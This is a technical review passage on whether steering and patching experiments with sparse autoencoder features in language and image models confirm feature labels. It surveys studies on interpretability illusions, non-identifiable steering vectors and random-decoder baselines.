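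The other feature was active on functions that add numbers. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it on while the model read a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. If the edit had only disrupted the model's arithmetic, there would be no particular reason to expect 3. The feature was also among the ten with the largest estimated influence when the unedited model worked through code that did add numbers. This is evidence that the model uses the feature without intervention, which steering can't show.

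### Where the Golden Gate label fits

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post by another SAE researcher, objects that the bridge label describes only the feature's strongest activity. The post estimates by eye from Anthropic's graph that the label fits less than 10% of the times the feature is active. At the median level of activity, Claude rated the text as irrelevant to the bridge. Clamping the feature to ten times its maximum can't test the label at that level, but clamping it to a tenth of its maximum might.

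A commenter replied that weak activations also affect the output less, so weighting each activation by its strength would be fairer. That seems right for judging how much of the feature's influence the label covers. But weighting doesn't make the label correct for the weak activations, and an alarm based on the code-error feature would still go off for many texts without errors.

The same problem appeared in GAN Dissection. In one case, people labelled a unit "sofa" after seeing its top 20 pictures, while the automatic method, which used 1,000 pictures, labelled it "ceiling". Steering the unit hard enough to produce a sofa would have supported the first label without showing how often the unit was active on ceilings.

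Steering strength also affects the likelihood ratio. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to recreate the demonstration with an open model, reports that steering worked best at about half the size of a typical activation and that the range of acceptable strengths was narrow. A faithful feature could therefore easily fail a test at one fixed strength, which lowers the ratio's numerator. Keeping the best of many strengths, as the D-Scope benchmark does, raises the denominator by giving unfaithful features more chances to succeed.

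### Testing labels on behaviour that nobody picked by hand

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) describes the earlier steering experiments as a way to verify the labels. It then reports a broader test of how steering 29 features related to social bias and politics affects the model's answers to standard sets of questions. Within a moderate range of strengths, steering left the model's general knowledge mostly intact. Many features also had the expected effect. For example, turning up one labelled as an anti-abortion stance made the model choose anti-abortion answers much more often.

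The results supported Premise 2 less well. The same feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. A feature labelled as awareness of gender bias raised the age bias score by 13% and the gender bias score by 10%. A conversation about the Golden Gate Bridge would be unlikely to reveal side effects like these, because nobody would think to ask the edited model about age or immigration.

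The gender-bias feature also leaves unclear what should count as a pass. Steering increased the bias score, though someone might expect more awareness of bias to reduce it. Anthropic points out that its labels describe the topic of the texts that activate a feature, not necessarily the direction of its effect. If either a rise or a fall would have counted as success, an unrelated feature that moved the score at all would have passed. The result doesn't provide much evidence about whether a label is right unless the label predicted the direction before the test.

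## Edits that work by a route the model does not normally use

Premise 3, that an edit acts through the model's ordinary computation, can fail even when both scores are good, because a network may be able to reach the same output in several ways. A second route can exist in a neural network by accident, unlike the second accelerator in the driving-school car, which someone had to install. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen, using a network small enough to work through by hand.

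### A dormant route in a three-unit network

The network takes a number *x*, multiplies it by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden units, and combines those with the weights (0, 2, 1):

*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*)

*y* = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*

The network copies its input to its output using only the unit *h*₃. The unit *h*₁ varies with the input but is *disconnected*, because its output weight is 0. The unit *h*₂ is *dormant*, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0.

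Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and on 5, and patches from the second run into the first. The two activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching *h*₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected.

Patching along a direction copies only the component of the activation in that direction. One example is the direction *v* = (1, 1, 0) ÷ √2, the sum of the *h*₁ and *h*₂ directions scaled to length one.

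1. The amount of *v* is 5 ÷ √2 in one run and 1 ÷ √2 in the other, a difference of 4 ÷ √2.
2. Adding that much of *v* adds (2, 2, 0), so (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1).
3. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

This patch gives the same result as patching *h*₃, although *h*₃ keeps its old value of 1. The disconnected unit's value differs between the runs, and the patch writes half of that difference into the dormant unit, whose output weight doubles it. Patching either of these two units alone leaves the output at 1.

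If a researcher proposed *v* as a feature for "the size of the input", it would pass tests of detection and control, because the amount of *v* is always *x* ÷ √2 and steering with α*v* raises the output by √2 × α. But in an unedited run nothing reaches the output through *v*, so the claim that the model uses *v* is false. Steering can mislead more easily than patching because the researcher chooses how much to add, and pushing the dormant unit alone would be enough to raise the output.

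An SAE trained on this network would probably not find *v*. Every activation is a multiple of (1, 0, 1), so writing to *h*₂ would not help the decoder reconstruct them. By the same reasoning, SAE features in an image generator should be less prone to this problem than directions trained to produce an edit. This is an inference, and imperfect reconstruction could weaken the protection.

The activation (3, 2, 1) never occurs in ordinary use, but neither does (1, 0, 5), which the harmless patch produced. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention create activations outside a model's natural range. The paper calls this divergence *pernicious* when it changes what we can learn from the intervention about the model's own mechanism. An unusual activation is therefore a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove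 that the edit worked by a route the model does not normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network, nobody knows in advance which successful interventions succeeded for the right reason.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. In their test sentences, Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The text stops just before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". Earlier work had found that some attention heads write a signal about the order of the names into the residual stream and later heads read it.

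They searched for a direction carrying this signal in the residual stream after layer 8 and in the hidden units of that layer's MLP, which processes each position separately and seemed to matter little for this task. They used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. The table gives the average percentage reduction in the model's log odds for the right name over the wrong one. At 100% the two names are equally likely, and above that the wrong name is more likely.

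| What the patch copies | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The middle row shows their main check for the illusion. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation can't affect anything later. If a direction is faithful, removing the part of it that lies in those dimensions should make little difference. For the MLP direction, doing so removed most of the effect. In a further check, this disconnected part distinguished the two name orders much better than the part that can affect later layers, as in the toy network.

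Patching the whole MLP activation slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction, and patching it had an even stronger effect. This is perhaps their most persuasive result, because random weights contain no learned information about names.

### Whether "illusion" is the right word

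Some of the developers of DAS disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the check to *h*₃, the unit the toy network normally uses to compute its output. The part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check rejects *h*₃ even though it is the correct unit.

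That number depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length, but Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length one. Rescaling the vector to that length gives the activation (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of exactly 5, so *h*₃ passes. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the drop larger, but it makes the drop smaller. However, *v* also passes after rescaling, because the output depends on only one combination of the units and the readable part of both directions is therefore a multiple of (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, *v* gives 2.6 and looks better than *h*₃. With or without rescaling, then, the check can't identify the working unit in the network that introduced the problem. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the readable part has 768 dimensions.

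Wu and colleagues question what counts as the model's own route. They note that computing *x* − *x* + *x* copies the input in two ways, and that neither has priority. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network, where rotating the axes turns *v* into the working unit. They argue that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP with other components that have different functions. The remaining alternative is that the MLP holds two strong signals about name order that cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because they expect a suitable direction to exist in any MLP between two components that communicate, so all those MLPs would have to contain cancelling signals.

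Wu and colleagues also question the size of the effect, since the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, against 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. They add that its 46.7% reduction in log odds could reflect a tiny change, because a shift in probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would also count as a reduction of about 50%. But GPT-2's preference for the right name averages about 33 to 1, and the reduction brings that down to roughly 6.5 to 1, which is not trivial. Their criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may have learned only to produce that answer, whereas they tested the direction for names on new names, objects and sentence templates.

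Makelov and colleagues establish that a successful patch, even one that works on new examples, does not show that the model uses the direction. Wu and colleagues establish that no simple geometric check defines an illusion, and that a dormant route is still part of the network. Finding such a route may reasonably count as a discovery for someone who wants to know what the model can do. But the claim that the model uses a direction is about unedited runs, and there the evidence favours Makelov and colleagues.

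None of this work tested an image model. Image transformers also contain MLPs, so they presumably have disconnected dimensions too. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where D-Scope already steers, because every update at a position has to pass through that stream.

### Interventions trained to succeed

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) treat the MLP result in GPT-2 (46.7% for one direction, −8% for the whole layer) as one case of a common pattern, in which a trained part of an activation changes the output more than the whole activation does. They ask how much of the extra effect comes from the network and how much comes from training that part.

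Their reference is *whole-state patching*, which copies the entire activation and involves no training. They prove that if one splits an activation into parts at right angles, then for small changes

effect of the whole ≈ effect of the part + effect of the rest

A part can therefore have a larger effect on the output than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. If the approximation held in the GPT-2 example, the rest of the MLP would contribute about −55%.

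That negative contribution need not come from a separate mechanism in the model. In one of their examples, changing the input moves a two-dimensional activation by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Patching the whole state raises the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by 1.207, because the patch also moves the second coordinate, which the input did not change. The leftover direction moves that coordinate back and contributes −0.207. Training that rewards a larger effect will favour the halfway direction, although (1, 0) describes the change exactly.

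Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how far the effect of a DAS edit exceeds that of changing the whole input in 14 language models. Just before the output, patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. DAS with its usual training objective exceeded this effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction could, typically by a factor of 1.6 to 3 depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, so that it aimed to match the effect of changing the input instead of rewarding ever larger effects, the typical result was within 3% of that target.

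In six smaller models, DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judges a film review that includes the verb "cherished". Patching the whole activation at that verb in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of changing the review, while patching one trained direction produced 86%. Almost all of the difference disappeared when the researchers held the model's attention fixed. Patching the trained direction had made later layers attend to the verb more than they normally would. An edit can therefore work by an unusual route if it changes which tokens the model attends to, as well as the information at those tokens.

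At 4,300 of the locations, the trained direction had a significant positive effect but whole-state patching did not. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the input.

The comparison mainly shows how much of a large effect to discount. It doesn't prove whether a direction is faithful. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 also had a larger effect than the whole activation, 140.7% against 123.6%, yet Makelov and colleagues had good independent evidence for it. In the toy network, *v* shows no excess even though it is unfaithful, because *v* and the whole activation both give 5.

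Tanyel and Ayvaz tested patching and say that their numbers don't carry over to steering. Steering still raises the question of whether an edit works by a route the model normally uses, and for image models the answer has to be inferred. D-Scope chooses directions by what activates them, so it doesn't directly select for a large effect, whereas CASL trains its vectors to produce edits that CLIP scores highly. *DreamReader* (2026), a toolkit for text-to-image models, includes a method that trains changes within a small subspace, and it reports that these changes reliably add a target concept to the picture. They were trained to do so, so their success is little evidence of whether the model normally draws the concept that way. One could compare their effects with those of copying the whole activation from a picture that already contains the concept, as RIEBench does with its raw baseline.

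### Strong pushes

Even along a direction that the model does use, a strong enough edit can work by an unusual route. If the added vector is at right angles to the activation, a strength of 0.2 on D-Scope's scale makes the activation 2% longer and barely changes its direction (its cosine with the original is 0.98). At 1.5, the top of the benchmark's range, the activation becomes 80% longer and the cosine falls to 0.55.

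The size of an edit is only a rough guide to whether it works by a route the model does not normally use. In the toy network, even a tiny push on the dormant unit produces an activation that never occurs naturally. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, the change was never larger than the difference between two ordinary activations.

Shabalin and colleagues sometimes succeeded in subtracting features in the image model FLUX.1, but this removed only small details and needed much more complex prompts than adding features did. If the model drew something mainly through one feature, subtracting that feature should remove more than small details. This hints that the features they subtracted are not the model's main route, though the evidence is only a few examples.

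*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) controls for steering strength by comparing methods at the same amount of visible change. It steers the 296 RIEBench pairs at several strengths and measures each method's gain in CLIP similarity at LPIPS distances of 0.15 and 0.25. At these distances, the SAE designs were hard to tell apart. Matching the visible change prevents a method from scoring higher just because it steers more strongly, but two images can differ equally from the original while the activations that produced them are unusual to very different degrees.

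### A label that holds over part of the range

A label may also be right at one steering strength and wrong at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, describe the usual test of a label as one cell of a grid. One axis is the strength, and the other is what the researcher steers with: a single feature, several features together, or a random direction. They tested more of these combinations in three small language models.

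In Qwen3-1.7B, they had labelled one feature "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active when the model denied having thoughts or feelings. They asked the model questions such as whether it was sentient:

| Amount of the feature added | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Based on the label, adding the feature should keep disclaimers common, but they became rarer. At +500, the model often wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes a range of activation, not what the direction does in general.

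However, the text at +500 was mostly poor. Only 12 of 96 replies were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Subtracting 200 units of a similarly labeled feature in Gemma-2-2B left the text nearly as varied as before. It reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% of replies, and every reply was written as "we", up from 5.6%. But given the label, one would expect subtracting the feature to reduce disclaimers, and the label doesn't indicate what should replace them. The Gemma result therefore contradicts its label less directly than the +500 result does, although its text is better. A search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no further clear example, and nobody knows how common the problem is.

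Standard checks for broken text also missed much of the damage. They test for loops and very short replies, and found no failures in some cells where the vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. CLIP scores can also miss damage to pictures, as MasaCtrl's smile edits showed.

As a control, this study used random directions that changed the activation's length and angle as much as the feature edits did. Subtracting three Qwen features together made the model fill recipes and repair instructions with meaningless codes in 7 of 72 replies. Random directions did this in 6 of 2,400. In Llama-3.1-8B, with edits of similar size, subtracting a single feature broke 12.5% of replies to unrelated tasks, and random directions broke none of 120.

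The D-Scope benchmark lacks a control that steers with a random direction of the same length, and these results suggest that this control may not be enough. If a feature outperforms the random direction, that rules out the explanation that any push would have the same effect. But networks seem to be more sensitive to feature directions than to random ones, so a feature might outperform a random direction even if its label is wrong. An image test should therefore also steer with other features, at the same length and under the same mask, and measure several properties at each strength. A feature labelled "smile" might add a smile at low strengths and mainly age the face at high ones, though no source here tested such a case.

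### Why some features need a harder push

How strongly a feature must be steered depends partly on its neighbours in the SAE's dictionary. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, studied features related to refusing harmful requests. For each, they found the smallest steering strength that raised a language model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. They compared this strength with the average cosine similarity between the feature's decoder direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours, a measure that doesn't require running the model.

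Features in crowded neighbourhoods generally needed less strength. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.546 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. It was −0.288 at the same layer number in the 2B model and disappeared in that model's deepest tested layer. In Llama-3.1-8B it was about −0.2. In Qwen3-8B, crowding did not predict the order at all among features that could reach the threshold. Crowding therefore gives at best a rough ranking of required strength, and only for this one behaviour.

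Khan and colleagues explain the pattern by overlap between feature directions. If two directions have a cosine of 0.4, adding 5 units of one also adds 2 units along the other. Neighbours that also promote refusal therefore strengthen the edit. In support of this, the neighbours of easily steered features pointed about 3.4 times as strongly towards refusal as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. But a feature whose neighbours point towards refusal probably points that way itself, so the study doesn't separate the neighbours' effect from the feature's own.

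If the explanation is right, a strong response to a small push is not a sign that a researcher has found the model's own unit for a concept. The edit may work partly because it also pushes a group of related features, which is relevant to whether many different directions could produce the same result. In an image model, pushing "red" might also push "crimson" and "warm light", so the picture would turn red easily even if "red" alone did little. A researcher could test this by steering with "red" while clamping the related features to their original values. Khan and colleagues left side effects for later work, so it is also unknown whether features that are easy to steer disturb more of the output.

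## When many different directions produce the same edit

Premise 4 was that an unfaithful feature would probably fail the editing test. If many different directions produce the same edit, that premise is false, because passing the test does little to distinguish the direction the researcher labeled from the others. The mathematical argument for this worry starts with the parts of an activation that the rest of the network ignores.

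### Directions that the output ignores

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering vectors are *non-identifiable*, meaning that the model's outputs can't determine which vector is the right one. For a small edit of strength α along *v*,

change in output ≈ α*Jv*

*J* is the *Jacobian*, a table of how much each output changes when a single entry of the activation increases by one. If *Jn* = 0 for some vector *n*, adding *n* to the activation doesn't change the output, so steering with *v* + *n* gives the same edit as steering with *v*.

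For example, suppose a tiny image model has an activation of three numbers and two outputs, redness and brightness. This is its (invented) Jacobian:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redness | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brightness | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Steering with *v* = (1, 0, 0) raises redness by 1 and leaves brightness unchanged. The vector *n* = (1, 1, −1) changes neither output, since both sums come to 1 − 1 = 0. Subtracting *n* from *v* gives *w* = (0, −1, 1), which therefore has the same effect as *v*. Yet *v* and *w* are at right angles, so a researcher comparing them by cosine would think they were unrelated.

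The two directions do differ as detectors. The activation (3, 2, 0), which produces a redness of 3, contains 3 of *v* but about −1.4 of *w*. An editing test on this prompt can't distinguish between the two directions, but data on when each is active might.

A second prompt could also separate *v* from *w*, because the Jacobian changes with the prompt. If redness depended only on unit 1 in some other picture, *v* would still add red there and *w* would not. This is one reason to try an edit in many settings, as Bau and colleagues did with doors. But some directions may have no effect on any prompt, and Venkatesh and Kurapath expect there to be many of these because the output tends to depend on the same part of the activation across prompts. More data of the same kind could not separate two candidates that differ only by such a direction.

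It is less clear how many directions a real model ignores. The toy model must ignore at least one, because it turns three numbers into two. GPT-2's MLP layers ignore some directions in their hidden units for the same reason. But a language model turns an activation of about 4,000 numbers into scores for about 50,000 possible tokens, and an image model typically produces even more pixel values, so neither has to ignore any direction in the residual stream completely. The proof requires at least one ignored direction, which its stated assumptions don't guarantee.

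Venkatesh and Kurapath rely instead on directions with a very small effect, which they estimate make up 86 to 94% of the activation space. They base this estimate on how activations vary between inputs, not on the Jacobian, so it could include directions that activations rarely move along but that would affect later layers if an edit used them.

In another part of their proof, they transform the activations and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate. This shows that two different networks can behave identically. But an editing test uses one network with fixed weights, and this part of the proof doesn't supply a second steering vector for that network.

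### Adding a random perpendicular vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on the language models Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They built steering vectors for formality, politeness and humour from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts each, then added a random vector at right angles to each one. They scored the replies to 100 new prompts using word lists and style. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference in score between the original and altered steering vectors was 0.08 standard deviations in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama, both below the 0.2 conventionally considered a small effect.

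They also expected the two sets of scores to correlate highly if the vectors were equivalent, but the correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. Randomness in the replies could partly explain why they weren't higher.

It is harder to explain why random vectors alone scored 96 to 101% as high as the steering vector. If the model ignored them, they should have had no effect. Random vectors also should not make text more polite on average, because each vector is as likely to be drawn as its opposite, and for small edits the two have opposite effects. The most likely explanation is that the score hardly responded to any steering, which would also explain why the altered vectors matched the originals.

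Venkatesh and Kurapath also say that part of a random vector does reach the output. They compare the steering vector to a steady wind and this part of the random vector to turbulence, which may carry as much energy but has no consistent direction. Two edits could therefore get the same politeness score but produce quite different text. So we can't tell from the experiments how many directions produce the same edit, though the argument still holds wherever some directions don't affect the output.

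### Assumptions that would restore uniqueness

Venkatesh and Kurapath draw on existing mathematical results to list four further assumptions that can pick out one vector from the equivalent ones. If the underlying traits vary independently and don't follow a bell curve, independent component analysis can recover their directions up to order and scale. If the true vector has few non-zero entries, one can look for the sparsest solution. Data from several environments can help if accidental correlations change between environments while the trait's effect stays the same. If the vector at one layer must map to the vector at the next in a known way, combining several layers can rule out candidates that fit a single layer.

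In the toy model, every vector equivalent to *v* has the form (1 + *t*, *t*, −*t*), and only (1, 0, 0) has a single non-zero entry. Sparsity therefore selects *v*. But it would select *v* even if the network normally made red through unit 3, so the reliability of the answer depends on the sparsity assumption. Venkatesh and Kurapath leave most of the practical testing of these conditions to future work.

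SAE training also favours sparsity, but in the number of features active at once, whereas the condition above requires few non-zero entries in the steering vector.

### A test where the true features are known

Nobody would propose *w* as a feature unless some method had produced it. In practice, the competing directions that matter are those a researcher could plausibly have found and labelled, such as features from an SAE that has learned the wrong dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) studied how well such dictionaries can score.

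They began with artificial activations so that they would know the true features. These were 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and they made each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. Then they trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. They counted a true feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.8 with it.

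When all the true features were equally common, three of the four SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of them. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each activation, recovered 99.9%.

When some true features were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the others recovered only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

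Counting every feature equally makes this look worse than it may be for ordinary use. Given the frequencies in the set-up, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of the times any feature is active, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. Missing the other 57% hardly affects reconstruction, but it matters to someone looking for a rare feature, and many interesting concepts are rare.

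The test showed that a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its features are wrong. It involved no editing, so it doesn't show whether those features would also pass an editing test.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to the language model Gemma-2-2B and trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12. They compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that keep something random:

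- *Frozen decoder:* the decoder directions stay at their random starting values.
- *Soft-frozen decoder:* each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- *Frozen encoder:* the encoder's weights stay random, so training can change only the threshold for each feature and the direction it adds.

These baselines perform about as well as trained SAEs. They score 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for automatic explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing.

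The editing test uses the RAVEL benchmark. A prompt mentions a city such as Paris, and the test transfers some SAE feature values from another city, such as Tokyo. The model should then place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others.

Below are the averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features.

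| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing score of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, and the editing score of 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen one. The headline figures therefore use the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline matches all of them.

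### How random the matching baseline is

A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start still has room to learn:

direction = 0.8 × random start + 0.6 × learned part

Both parts have length one and are at right angles, so the result also has length one (0.64 + 0.36 = 1). If the learned part pointed exactly at a real feature of the model, the whole direction would have a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

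Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has essentially no chance of getting within a cosine of 0.8 of a given real feature. That is right if only the random starts matter, but a direction can contain much of a feature without getting that close to it. They chose 0.8 partly because ordinary SAEs stay near their random start early in training, when they already reconstruct activations fairly well. The soft-frozen SAE may therefore be closer to an ordinary SAE partway through training than to a random one.

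They also tried stricter limits. The middle column gives the largest learned part each limit allows. All the SAEs in the table started from directions drawn evenly from the whole space.

| Minimum cosine with random start | Largest learned part | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.681 |
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.562 |

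Editing scores vary by roughly 0.03 to 0.05 between training runs, so the first four rows are hard to tell apart, but the drop to the last row is clear. Allowing a learned part of only 0.31 closes about three-quarters of the gap between a frozen decoder and a trained one. This weakens the claim that random directions edit as well as learned ones, but mostly random directions can apparently still edit well if they include a small learned part. A good editing score is therefore poor evidence that the labelled direction is accurate.

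The comparison across sparsity levels gives a similar result. With 160 or more active features, the fully frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, the average of 0 for changing the target and close to 1 for preserving everything else. The frozen decoder's gain over that baseline is only about a third to a half of the trained SAE's, though Korznikov and colleagues describe its performance as surprisingly good.

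The same point applies to their other results. In layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAE scored 0.51 and the frozen decoder 0.49. In Llama-3-8B, the scores were 0.53 and 0.49. These scores are close mainly because the trained SAEs hardly edited anything. Across all the frozen versions and models, the trained SAE was significantly better in 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

Bad directions may not fully explain even the remaining gap. The test puts the SAE's edited reconstruction back into the model, and the frozen decoder reconstructs activations much less accurately, which alone could lower its score.

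RAVEL also trains a mask that selects which of the 73,728 features to transfer, rather than testing a single feature, so many weak contributions can add up to a strong edit. With so many directions in 2,304 dimensions, even a random dictionary can approximate a wide range of changes. As with RIEBench's raw-activation baseline, success may depend more on the information in the transferred activation than on how the SAE divides it into features. This control estimates how often a trained selection from a partly random dictionary can edit a fact, but Premise 4 requires the corresponding figure for one labelled feature.

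### Dictionaries that work alike but contain different features

Fully trained SAEs can also be competing alternatives to one another. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from language models and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. The smaller training sets gave nearly the same reconstruction quality. Scores for automatic explanation and for editing on RAVEL fluctuated as the data increased, without steadily improving.

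The features themselves were less alike. Ghosh and colleagues paired each feature with one in the 500-million SAE, separately by encoder and by decoder direction. They counted a strict match when both methods chose the same partner and both cosines were above 0.7. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Training activations | Strict matches, BatchTopK | Strict matches, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
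| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Even with 5 million activations, the encoder and decoder gave the same partner for 67% of BatchTopK features. But partners can still differ. In one pair with middling similarity, one feature was for medical topics such as cancer and the other was for mathematical expressions and code.

The match rates are low partly because the smaller SAEs had limited data, and they rise steadily with more. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features would eventually agree if training succeeded and there were only one best dictionary. The second condition restates the uniqueness claim, so the proof can't support it.

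They also cite earlier studies in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learned substantially different features. One of those studies found that the unstable features lie in groups of dimensions that recur from run to run. The SAEs therefore learn different axes for the same space, as in the two descriptions of the car's motion.

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether matched features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with different random seeds also have the same effect on a model's output. The models were DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into vectors but don't generate images. Li compared the change in output from removing a feature with the change from removing its match. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first.

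The pass rate was 12% in layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% in layer 11 of SigLIP and 70% in layer 11 of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. Some pairs failed despite having similar directions, including 208 of the 512 pairs in layer 6 with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7. The second SAE had usually not just split the feature into pieces, because even a weighted combination of all its features raised the number of passes in layer 6 only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560.

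Li also used SAEs with frozen random decoders as a control, and none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. The test is much harder to pass by luck than a test of one property, because it compares the whole change in the output. A random feature could make a picture redder, and pass a test for redness, without reproducing everything the original feature does.

As an extra check, researchers can test whether features from several independently trained SAEs produce the same detailed change. If they do, the edit is less likely to depend on an accident of one training run. In Li's three settings, 50, 211 and 368 of 640 sampled features passed with all four other SAEs. Passing does not establish uniqueness, since all the SAEs had the same training recipe and could share its biases.

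### Using an SAE to explain a steering vector

Researchers sometimes start with a steering vector that works and pass it through an SAE to find out which features it contains. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that the resulting list can be badly misleading.

Their main example is a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B. They built it by averaging the difference in activations across 340 pairs of contrasting answers. When they passed it through an SAE, feature 4888 was the strongest, at 95.0. Feature 4888 was also the strongest for a vector of zeros, at 89.1, and the two vectors shared four of their top five features.

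The cause is the constant that the encoder adds for each feature. Ordinary activations have a large component that is present whatever the text, and the constants offset it. Taking a difference between activations removes that component, so the constants activate features by themselves. Making the steering vector longer doesn't restore the component.

An SAE also can't represent a negative amount of a feature. Of the features active on either kind of answer, 51.2% were more active on the non-corrigible answers, so the steering vector should reduce them. An SAE sets such features to zero instead, and it may also activate an unrelated feature. Features 14004 and 3517 have a cosine of −0.82, so subtracting 5 units of 14004 adds 4.1 units along 3517. The SAE's decomposition of the vector included 3517, although that feature was rarely active on either set of prompts.

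Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the two sets of activations separately and then subtracting the feature values, so that the differences can be negative and the SAE receives only ordinary activations. They had not yet tested this. The dense direction in the D-Scope benchmark is also a difference between activations, so an SAE would probably decompose it incorrectly in the same way, but this is an inference from language models.

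The steering vector would work just as well if every label on the list of features were wrong, so its success does not test whether the labels are correct.

### A comparable control for images and music

Xu and colleagues tested 15 SAE designs on three image generators with two search methods, and the average gain was positive in every case, ranging from 0.0138 to 0.0334. Many dictionaries therefore contain a feature that moves a picture towards a phrase such as "red dress". We can't tell from the gains alone whether these features all have roughly the same direction or many different ones that work.

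A frozen-decoder SAE would help measure how easily the wrong features pass the test. A researcher could train several on the same image activations, collect the top patches for each random feature, and search them for "red dress" in the usual way. The researcher would then run the selected features through the same test as the trained ones, with the same mask and edit lengths. Each language-model SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' study took about 12 hours to train on a single graphics processor, so training several should be feasible.

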